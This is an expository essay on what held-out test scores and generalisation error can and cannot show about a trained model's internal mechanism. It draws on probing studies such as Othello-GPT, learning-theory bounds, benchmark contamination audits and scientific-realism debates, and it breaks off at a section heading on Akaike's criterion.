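# Generalisation error and predictive success as evidence about the internal structure of learned models

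## Scores, functions and mechanisms in a learned model

Generalisation error is the standard measure of how good a machine-learning model is. It is the average penalty a model's predictions would incur on new data of the same kind as its training data, and researchers estimate it by testing the model on examples kept out of training. It measures only predictions, but people also draw conclusions from it about the model's internal structure. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that a large network trained to predict the next word accurately "is learning a world model". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in her post *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, quotes him alongside researchers who attribute the same success to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text. Both camps accept that the models predict text well, but they disagree about what happens inside them.

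### Training, loss and the test set

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of a buyer at the Groningen market who wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour, scored from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and its softness, scored from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Each mango is a point in a square, and a model is any rule that marks off part of the square as "good". The mangoes the buyer has already tasted form the training set, and training is the search for a rule that fits them. Image recognition has the same form but uses many more numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, the input is the colour values of every pixel and the output is a class such as "frog" or "truck".

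The loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. For classification, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so its loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and each setting of the weights makes it a particular function. Training typically starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that tend to lower the loss on the training examples.

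A low loss on the training set proves little by itself. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, any number of functions fit a finite set of examples perfectly and still differ on everything else. What matters is the expected loss on new cases, which is the generalisation error:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

Here y is the correct answer for x, and E stands for the average over pairs (x, y) from a stated probability distribution. With the 0-or-1 loss, R(f) is just the probability that the model mislabels a randomly picked case. Nobody knows the distribution of all mangoes or all photographs, so nobody can calculate R(f) exactly. What one can do is set aside n labelled examples before training, the test set or held-out data, and average the loss over them:

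estimate of R(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A model that mislabels 300 of 10,000 held-out pictures has an estimated generalisation error of 3%. If the test examples are drawn independently from the stated distribution and were not used to train or choose the model, a large test set is provably likely to give an estimate close to the true error.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls R(f) the risk, and notes that some people use "generalisation error" for the gap between the loss on training examples and the loss on new ones. A model that is wrong on half of its training cases and half of all new cases has a gap of zero, but its R(f) is one half. Below, "generalisation error" always means R(f).

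R(f) also depends on the distribution as much as on the model. Inputs that are rare under the distribution barely affect the average, and inputs that never occur under it have no effect. If the buyer trains and tests on Groningen mangoes and then moves to a market with another variety, the old figure no longer applies. Such a change is called a distribution shift.

### Inside the network

A network computes a series of intermediate results between its input and its output. Andreas (2024) describes these steps for a language model in the recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*. The network starts by turning each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The first layer computes a new vector for each position from these vectors, partly through attention, which brings in information from other positions. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's vectors.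 The network then uses the last layer's vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers in all these vectors are the network's activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input, and researchers look in the activations for traces of what the input is about.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on move sequences from Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs by sandwiching them. The network received only sequences of tile names, such as C4, and never a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top-ranked next move in held-out games was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. To test whether the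 network had memorised games, they trained it again without any game that opens on C5, which removes a quarter of the possible games, and the error rate was still only 0.02%. Recall of whole games therefore cannot explain the score, but the result leaves open whether anything in the activations corresponds to the board.

A representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that later computation can use. Machine-learning researchers often apply the word to any activity between input and output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses it more narrowly and proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation. The internal state has to carry information about a feature, the system has to be able to exploit that information, doing so has to enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has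 to play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink that the printer had in stock. A walker who steers by the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. If its owner could use it only to soak up spilled milk, it would not meet the conditions for representing the streets or the ink.

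A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For Othello-GPT, Li, Hopkins and colleagues recorded the activations after each move together with the true position, and trained a two-layer probe to tell whether a given tile was empty, black or white. The best probe, which read the seventh layer, was wrong on 1.7% of tiles in held-out positions, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Andreas stresses that a probe has to be very simple, since a powerful one might compute the answer from any remaining traces of the input. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) points out that even a simple probe establishes only that the information can be extracted, and gives no evidence that the network uses it.

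Researchers use causal intervention to test whether a model uses the information encoded in its activations. They change the activations and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc's colour changed, then let the network finish its computation. If the network relies on the encoded board, its predictions should fit the altered position, including moves that would be illegal in the real game. They concluded from these trials that the encoded board plays a causal part in the predictions. Researchers can also delete a piece of information and see whether performance suffers, as in *Amnesic Probing*.

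### Two ways to add

Suppose two programs add pairs of numbers from 10 to 99. There are 8,100 such ordered pairs. The first program looks up each sum in a table where an engineer has entered all 8,100 answers. The second uses the school method. For 47 + 85, it adds the units (7 + 5 = 12), writes 2 and carries 1, then adds the tens and the carry (4 + 8 + 1 = 13), and returns 132.

Both programs have a generalisation error of exactly zero on two-digit pairs, so no test set drawn from this distribution, however large, can distinguish them.

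If both programs are given 347 + 285, the table returns nothing because it has no such row, while the school method handles one more column and returns 632. A claim about the function covers a program's output for every possible input, including inputs that no test contained. Of the two programs, "this program adds whole numbers" is therefore true only of the school method.

A claim about the mechanism concerns the internal steps. Another program could add 285 to 347 by starting at 347 and adding one 285 times. It also returns 632, and given enough time it agrees with the school method on every pair of whole numbers, yet it has no columns and no carry. Someone who knew all its outputs would still not know how it worked. Someone who knows the full mechanism can derive the function from it, and can then compute the score for any distribution. Arguments from good predictions to internal structure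 have to go from the score back to the mechanism, which is harder.

The example slightly understates what held-out testing can show, because the engineer's table is complete. A program that stored only the 6,000 pairs in its training set would fail a test on the remaining 2,100. Held-out testing therefore rules out the crudest mechanism, a copy of the training examples, but not every other mechanism that falls short of addition.

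Trained networks show the same split between score and function. *Rational Transductors* (2026) reports that a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, learned to add 20-digit numbers but got 0% right at 100 digits. A modified architecture that keeps a running state along the sequence learned the exact carrying rule and made no errors up to 1,000 digits. The standard transformer could not have stored a table of answers, because there are roughly 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far more than any network could hold. It computed some general procedure that agrees with addition at the trained length and fails beyond it. Most real cases probably lie between memorising the answers and learning the algorithm.

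The training data also matters. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, were trained on 5-digit sums with the steps of long addition written out. They then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. Without such worked steps, there is little reason to expect a network to learn the human method. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers learning addition mastered the leading digit first and the units last, whereas a person who carries has to start with the units. This order is evidence against assuming that a network that adds correctly must add as people do, though it does not establish how the trained network works.

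### Senses of "world model"

All of these distinctions apply to the claim that a network contains a world model, and the term "world model" is itself ambiguous. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) note in *Beyond World Models* that it has no universally accepted definition. Researchers use it in at least three ways.

In one sense, a world model maps inputs to states of the domain. For example, something in the network encodes the board position given the moves so far, or a city's location given its name. Andreas compares this to a printed map of the solar system, which lets a reader work out many facts that nobody had to list in advance, but not where the planets will be in three weeks.

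In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, a world model usually means a transition function, which takes the present state and an action and returns the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a large network to model an agent's environment and then a small controller that used it to choose actions. In such systems, engineers build the world model as a separate part and know where it is. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model of the usual kind also fits the formal definition if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the transition appends that token to the text. Any text generator has a world model in this sense, so having one is no evidence that a network represents cities or board games. A substantive claim that a network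 has a world model has to name the domain whose states the network is supposed to encode.

The strictest usage asks for a representation that researchers can decode and that the network also uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give it a precise form. Split the network into two stages, f₁ from the input to some internal activity and f₂ from that activity to the output. Let α be the process by which a state w of the world produces an input. The internal activity contains a world model if there is a simple function g that reads the activity, and a simple description φ of the world, such that

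φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every state w, at least to a good approximation. In other words, reading the network's activity gives the same result as describing the world directly. Their main illustration is a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Here w includes the reviewer's state of mind, φ is a human judgement of the sentiment, and g simply reads that one neuron.

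Both functions have to be simple (g is often linear), because an arbitrarily complicated g could extract almost anything from almost any activity. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same thing straight from the input. This condition matters in practice, since statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough geography, and *World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that a probe for the location of cities may pick up no more than that. A world model counts as "emergent" only if it cannot be read just as simply from the output, which excludes an encoding of sentiment in a network whose task is to report sentiment. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of what the network does. The review network passed this last test, because it wrote negative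 reviews when the researchers fixed the neuron at one value and positive reviews when they fixed it at another.

The definition covers states but not the effects of actions, so it makes the first sense stricter without covering the second. Under this definition, even perfect performance is not enough to infer a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg observe that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves, and they see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. Other researchers define the term by behaviour. The tic-tac-toe program has a world model under a behavioural definition, which concerns the function a system computes, but not under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which concerns the mechanism. Some of the disagreement over whether language models have world models comes from people using different definitions.

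A low generalisation error is a claim about a model's score on one distribution, and a test set can directly support it. Sutskever's inference needs a low error to support much more than that. The remaining question is which of the three claims, about the score, the function and the mechanism, a low error is evidence for, and under what conditions.

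## Why machine learning judges models on held-out data

Researchers score models on held-out data for two reasons, neither of which concerns a model's internal structure. The statistical reason is that a short theorem bounds how far such a score is likely to be from the true generalisation error. The institutional reason is that, from the 1980s, the US agencies that funded speech and language research used such scores to compare projects.

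### Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose an engineer finishes a model before anyone looks at the test set, and the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1. If the n test cases come independently from the stated distribution, each one's loss is an independent random number whose expected value is R, the generalisation error. The test score is the mean of n such numbers. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the probability that this mean misses R by more than a margin e:

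P(|estimate − R| > e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives e = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test examples, e is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.014. The model from the previous section that mislabels 300 of 10,000 pictures therefore has an estimated error of 3%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Because the margin is proportional to 1/√n, halving it requires four times as many examples, and a test set of 100 gives a margin of almost 14 points. These margins are somewhat wider than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1. For right-or-wrong scoring, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, use an exact calculation that gives at most ±1 point for 10,000 examples.

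The formula contains only the number of test cases and the margin, so it applies equally to a table of sums, the school method of addition and a network with a billion weights. A tester can therefore measure a model's error without understanding the model or even seeing its weights. For the same reason, a tester could not distinguish the two adding programs by their test scores.

When data are too scarce to set many examples aside, researchers use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, then average the ten results. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, used a close variant on 699 breast-cancer cases. He held out a random tenth, trained on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. A single decision tree, which classifies a case by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, averaged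 5.9% errors, while a "forest" of many trees that vote averaged 2.9%. Every round trains a new model, so cross-validation measures how well a training procedure does on average. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to that average, because the rounds share training data.

### Bounds that depend on the class of models

Training examples cannot serve as test cases in the same way, because training uses them to choose the model. One solution is to require accurate error estimates for all candidate models at once. With k candidates and n examples, the probability that at least one estimate is off by more than e is at most 2k exp(−2ne²). With 10,000 examples, going from one candidate to 1,000 increases the 95% margin of error only from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

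For a neural network, however, the candidates are all the possible settings of its weights. A network with 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each has about 2 to the power of 53 million settings. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the formula gives a margin of about 19. The error is always between 0 and 1, so this bound doesn't rule out any possible value.

Learning theorists therefore replaced the raw count with finer measures of a model class's complexity. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match coin flips. For examples x₁ to xₙ and random labels σ₁ to σₙ, each +1 or −1, it is

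E[max over h in the class of (1/n) × (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ))]

If none of the functions a model can compute matches random labels well, then one that fits the real labels has probably found a real pattern, and its error on new cases should be close to its training error. Bounds on generalisation error based on this reasoning seemed to link good prediction to a property of the model. Successful networks would generalise because they could compute only a limited range of functions, despite their many weights.

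Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any training settings. One of these networks, a small version of the Inception architecture with the 1.65 million weights used above, fitted 100% of the random labels but got 9.78% of the test pictures right, about what guessing among ten classes gives. The same network trained on the true labels also fitted its training set perfectly, but got 85.75% of the test pictures right. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

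A class that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to its maximum of 1, so the resulting bound on generalisation error is trivial. Bounds based on the VC dimension have the same problem. Uniform stability, another classical approach, measures how much replacing one training example can change an algorithm's output. It does not depend on the labels, so it cannot explain why the same algorithm generalises with true labels and fails with random ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether regularisation, the standard set of techniques for discouraging overfitting, was responsible. Switching off two such techniques lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%. Sterkenburg and colleagues summarise the puzzle as an algorithm that generalises well even though it does not have a simple model class.

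The experiment ruled out one explanation of why networks score well on held-out data. It did not undermine the held-out test itself, which the networks trained on random labels failed. It does not rule out every bound on generalisation error either, since a bound that also takes account of the data, or of the particular solution that training finds, could still be informative.

A bad score is also poor evidence about what a network contains. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images. Training such a network further on new images with true labels sometimes worked better than starting from scratch, and sometimes worse. A model that performs at chance level on its original task can therefore have internal structure that is useful for another.

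### The common task method

Test sets are older than most of this theory. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt dates the first benchmarks, shared datasets on which researchers compare models, to pattern-recognition work in the late 1950s. Benchmarks were used to some extent in the 1960s, almost vanished in the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s.

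Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, did much to bring about the revival. He required the speech and language groups he funded to take regular tests on common data. According to *Fairness and machine learning* (2021), researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. A prototype of TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech with separate training and test portions, came out on CD-ROM in December 1988.

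In *50 Years of Data Science*, Donoho calls this arrangement the Common Task Framework, a name he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman, and considers it the unappreciated reason for the success of predictive modelling. It needs a public training set, competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a referee who scores their entries on test data they cannot see. An official can then choose between rival theories of speech by comparing error rates, and researchers can see within hours whether a change has helped.

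The method has since spread well beyond funding decisions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls it the "iron rule" of machine learning, because researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score. Under this rule, they can publish an improvement without explaining why it works.

### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians were slower to accept predictive accuracy as the main standard. Breiman described two cultures in his field, both of which picture nature as a black box that turns inputs x into outputs y. The data modelling culture assumes a particular random process inside the box, such as a linear equation plus noise, then estimates its parameters and checks the fit. The algorithmic modelling culture treats the inside of the box as unknown, looks for any function that predicts y from x, and judges it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman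 guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture.

Breiman thought that statisticians drew conclusions about nature that their methods could not support. When a statistician fits an assumed model, the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and they may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it badly. The usual checks seldom reveal a poor match. Breiman once simulated seven-dimensional data with a controlled departure from linearity, and the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the departure was extreme. He considered accuracy on a test set a better sign of how closely a model reproduces what nature does.

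In a reply published with the paper in Statistical Science, David Cox objected that people often need predictions under conditions quite unlike those of the data. He asked what would happen to the number of cancer cases in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. Existing records address such a question only indirectly, and Cox thought that prediction then became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He conceded that a black box may do better at short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. In another reply, Bradley Efron wrote that prediction alone "is only occasionally sufficient". He said that the post office is happy with any program that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but that most statistical surveys aim to identify causes.

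Breiman agreed with Cox about the X-rays. He replied to Efron that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith one can put in the variables it identifies as important. He was inferring structure from predictive accuracy, though the structure of nature rather than of the model. His own experiments give reason to be careful with this inference. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data. Accuracy may well be necessary for trusting such a picture, but it did not single out one of the 32 solutions.

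### Chomsky and Norvig

The same dispute arose over language in 2011, when Noam Chomsky told a symposium at MIT that work on statistical models of language relied on a notion of success that was new in the history of science, because it "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, replied in an essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agreed that engineering success is not the sole measure of science, but argued that it is evidence, though not proof, that a model is also scientifically successful.

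Part of the dispute is about which functions statistical models can compute. In 1957, Chomsky gave "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of a grammatical sentence that no English speaker had encountered before, and the same words in reverse order as an ungrammatical one. He argued that a statistical model could not tell them apart. Norvig cites a 2001 result by Fernando Pereira, whose model, trained on newspaper text, gave the first sentence 200,000 times the probability of the second. To make sure that Chomsky's example had not appeared in the training text, Norvig built a cruder model from books published between 1800 and 1954. It still gave the grammatical order about 10,000 times the probability of the reverse.

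Another of Chomsky's examples is stronger. English requires "I never, ever, ever fiddle" but "she never, ever, ever fiddles", however many times the speaker repeats "ever". A model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words cannot apply this rule once the repetitions push the subject out of range. Norvig accepts this but replies that it counts only against that kind of model. The argument soundly excludes a mechanism, but it depends on sentences so rare that they would barely affect the average loss on a test set of ordinary text.

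Chomsky also objects, in Norvig's summary, that statistical models simulate language in completely the wrong way, since people do not choose a word by consulting a table of probabilities. This objection is about the mechanism in speakers. Pereira's result has no bearing on it, because a model can rank sentences as people do while using a different mechanism.

Norvig gives an example much like the two adding programs. When n justices of the US Supreme Court meet and each shakes hands with all the others, the number of handshakes can be found from the formula n(n − 1)/2 or from a table of totals for n from 0 to 9. He regards the formula and the table as the same theory because they agree for every n that can occur, though he grants that the table would be less useful if Congress added a seat. Anyone who prefers the formula for that reason cares about more than its accuracy for the current court.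 Chomsky's demand for insight is at least partly a demand of this kind. The next section discusses the distinction between predictive and explanatory modelling.

### Many users, one test set

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model that nobody has adjusted to the test set. Hardt notes that statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault, while machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. Thousands of people then tested their models on them, changed the models and tested again.

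In principle this can ruin the estimate. Suppose a competitor submits 1,000 sets of coin-flip answers to a yes-or-no task with 10,000 test items. Each set scores close to 50%. The competitor reverses all the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer for each item across the 1,000 sets. The combined answers will score about 60% on this test set, although the competitor has learned nothing that would help with new items. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, the margin was only 2.3 points. The error is larger here because the competitor used earlier scores to build the final entry.

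Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a defence in which analysts access the test data only through a differentially private algorithm, which typically adds random noise so that no single example has much influence on the answer. In practice, reusing ordinary test sets has caused less overfitting than the theory suggests. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants could repeatedly check their progress on one test set, but a second, used only once, decided the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

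Recht and colleagues checked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two most popular image benchmarks, by building a new test set for each. They collected 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the same sources the original creators used, and copied the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. They ran models from a decade of research on both the old and the new sets.

| Model | Benchmark | Original test accuracy | New test accuracy |
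|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on the original set | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Random features (before deep learning) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Best model on the original set | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error of about one point cannot explain these drops. If a decade of tuning to the old test sets were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had the most opportunity to benefit from that tuning, but they tended to lose less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

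Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest pictures from their candidate pool. A small distribution shift, caused by details of how people select and check photographs, had therefore lowered the best ImageNet model's score by almost eleven points. A score that changes this much between two sets that careful researchers tried to make alike is a weak basis for a general claim that a model recognises objects, let alone for a claim about how it does so.

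Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, explains the success of benchmarks by the model rankings they produce. Accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets, but the order of models often does. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, made it as unlike ImageNet as they could apart from its size, and trained the main ImageNet architectures on it from scratch. The architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This supports the claim that one way of building and training a model predicts better than another over a range of tasks.

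### Test items in the training data

Modern language models train on much of the public internet, and outsiders usually cannot find out which text was included. If a test item and its answer were in the training data, the item is not held out, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply, however large the test set is.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents this for a benchmark the company had itself released eighteen months earlier. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its change passes hidden tests. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix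 or the exact wording of the task. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID.

In the same audit, OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and judged that 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had serious defects in their tests or descriptions. Some hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair could fail, and a model that had seen the answer had an advantage. One problem in Django, a framework for building websites, required a parameter called "edit_only" that its description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1, and a guess that the hidden tests would check for it.

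The audit undermines the one conclusion about mechanism that held-out testing seemed to establish, that the model does more than store its training examples. If the test items may be among those examples, stored answers could explain the score. The audit shows recall only for certain problems, so it does not establish how many points of any model's score come from memory.

Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before the test. This makes the ranking fairer, but the score still does not estimate error on unseen cases. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, that researchers treat test data as leaked as soon as anyone posts them online or sends them to a model over a network. Researchers would then have to write new test items continually. OpenAI recommended moving to another benchmark,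 SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder cases of recall. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro as well, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

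## The argument from predictive success to internal structure

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar inference. Scientists accept theories about electrons and genes, which nobody can see unaided, largely because those theories predict well. Scientific realists conclude that the theories are at least roughly true. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and he and Richard Boyd became leading defenders of this "no-miracles argument". For a trained network, it would go as follows:

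1. The network predicts well on cases it has never met.
2. If its internal workings roughly matched the process that produced the data, one would expect it to predict well.
3. If they did not match, success on this scale would be extremely unlikely.
4. So they probably match.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is easier to check for networks than for science. In science, we can read the theory but are unsure whether the hidden parts of the world fit it. With Othello-GPT, we know the rules of the game but are unsure what the network contains, and researchers can at least examine the network.

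### Selection for success

Bas van Fraassen denied that the success of science needs explaining in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes his comparison of successful theories to well-adapted organisms. Only the successful ones survive, so it is hardly surprising that the theories we have are successful. He held that science aims only at "empirically adequate" theories, whose predictions about observable things are all true. *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism* points out that a theory must be empirically adequate to be true, but that this is not enough. For a network, empirical adequacy corresponds to a claim about the function, that its outputs are right for every input, whereas the realist wants something closer to a claim about the mechanism.

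The selection reply seems to apply even better to networks than to theories. Training selects weights for low loss, and developers then keep the versions with the best held-out scores. A released network has a low loss because developers would not have released it otherwise.

But selection for low training loss cannot by itself explain success on new cases, because the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels went through the same selection and did no better than guessing on the test pictures. Selection by test score explains why the surviving model did well on that test set, but not why it keeps doing well on later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection for science, noting that one may still ask why a particular theory succeeds and that the answer may lie in what the theory claims about unobservable things. *The Coincidentalist Reply to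 the No-Miracles Argument* defends van Fraassen by arguing that someone who has explained why we chose successful theories need not also explain why each one succeeds.

That defence is less convincing for a network, whose weights and input fully determine its output. The network's mechanism explains why it succeeds, but that mechanism need not resemble the process that produced the data. The complete table of two-digit sums also has a mechanism that explains its perfect score.

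Another objection is that the argument leaves out base rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also comes out positive for one healthy person in ten. If 1% of people have the disease, then out of 1,000 people, all 10 who are ill test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 who are healthy. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 9% chance of being ill. Similarly, success is weak evidence of truth if roughly true theories are rare among the candidates, and nobody knows how rare they are. The philosopher John Worrall replies that the no-miracles argument was never meant as a calculation of probabilities.

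For networks, the base rate depends largely on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning system to prefer some functions over others. Researchers can investigate the base rate by training many networks on tasks with known rules and examining how those networks work. It is much less certain whether the results would apply to a large language model.

### Laudan's list

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, used the history of science to attack the link between success and truth. He listed twelve theories that were once successful but whose central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, refer to nothing:

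- in astronomy and mechanics, crystalline spheres and circular inertia
- in chemistry and the study of heat, phlogiston (a substance that burning was supposed to release), caloric and the vibratory theory of heat
- in the study of electricity and light, electrical effluvia and two aethers, one electromagnetic and one optical
- in medicine and biology, the bodily humours, vital forces and spontaneous generation
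- in geology, catastrophism with its worldwide flood

He guessed that for every successful theory whose terms do refer, one could find half a dozen like these. Even a theory about real things can succeed while being badly wrong about them, as structural geology did between 1920 and 1960, when most geologists believed that continents do not move sideways. Truth does not guarantee success either. In the eighteenth century, the atomic theory of chemistry did so poorly that most chemists gave it up.

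Laudan counts a theory as successful if it "worked well", which includes explaining many things as well as predicting them. Some of his examples, such as humoral medicine, would probably fail a numerical test on held-out cases. The optical aether is a stronger example. Augustin Fresnel's theory treated light as a wave in this elastic medium and implied that a bright spot would appear in the middle of a round object's shadow. Experimenters found the spot, but physicists later abandoned the aether.

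In 1989 Worrall used Fresnel's case to defend a more modest position, structural realism. Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects and transmits survived in James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, but his view that light was a vibration in an elastic medium did not. Worrall concluded that success is evidence for the structure a theory describes but not for its account of what things are. This is close to the distinction between function and mechanism. The equations give the brightness of the reflected light for any angle and material, and the elastic medium was Fresnel's mechanism for producing it. Structural realists would object that the equations also describe real relations among unobservable things. Even so, a structural realist about networks could claim at most that relations among a network's activations mirror relations in the domain, and would still not know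 what steps the network takes to compute its answers.

Other realists credit only the parts of a false theory that produced its success, which *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2022) calls the "success fueling" components. Those parts are hard to identify without hindsight. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier correctly predicted where astronomers would find Neptune, but some of their assumptions were false. The task is easier with a network, because causal interventions can show which parts its predictions depend on.

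### Prediction and accommodation

Most defenders of the no-miracles argument now restrict it to novel predictions, because a theory gets little credit for fitting data that its author built it to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, records the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another person predicts the same hundred results before any toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both predict heads on the last toss, but most people would trust only the second person's prediction. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the second person probably has a reliable method.

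The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed before the data usually has other evidence behind it, and that this evidence explains prediction's apparent advantage. Many philosophers now take a middle position, weak predictivism, on which successful prediction matters only as a sign of some other feature that supports the hypothesis.

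*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) proposes that predictive success is a sign that a scientist has avoided overfitting. In its example, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie fits hers to all the data from the start. Real data contain random errors, and a theory that follows them too closely will predict badly. Penny's success is therefore evidence that she did not overfit, which Annie's close fit cannot provide. Penny's advantage disappears if both propose the same theory, or if an observer can calculate directly how well each theory balances fit against simplicity.

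A network tested on held-out data is in Penny's position. The test is informative because nobody can tell from the network's millions of weights whether it has fitted noise. But Hitchcock and Sober ask only whether Penny's theory will be more accurate in future. Her success doesn't give the same support to the claim that the entities her theory describes exist.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that prediction also has a drawback, because data that came after a theory are more likely to have been manipulated or fabricated than data that came before it. This matters less for a benchmark whose answers were fixed before the model existed, but if test items leaked into the training data, the model may be recalling answers rather than predicting them.

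### Akaike's criterion

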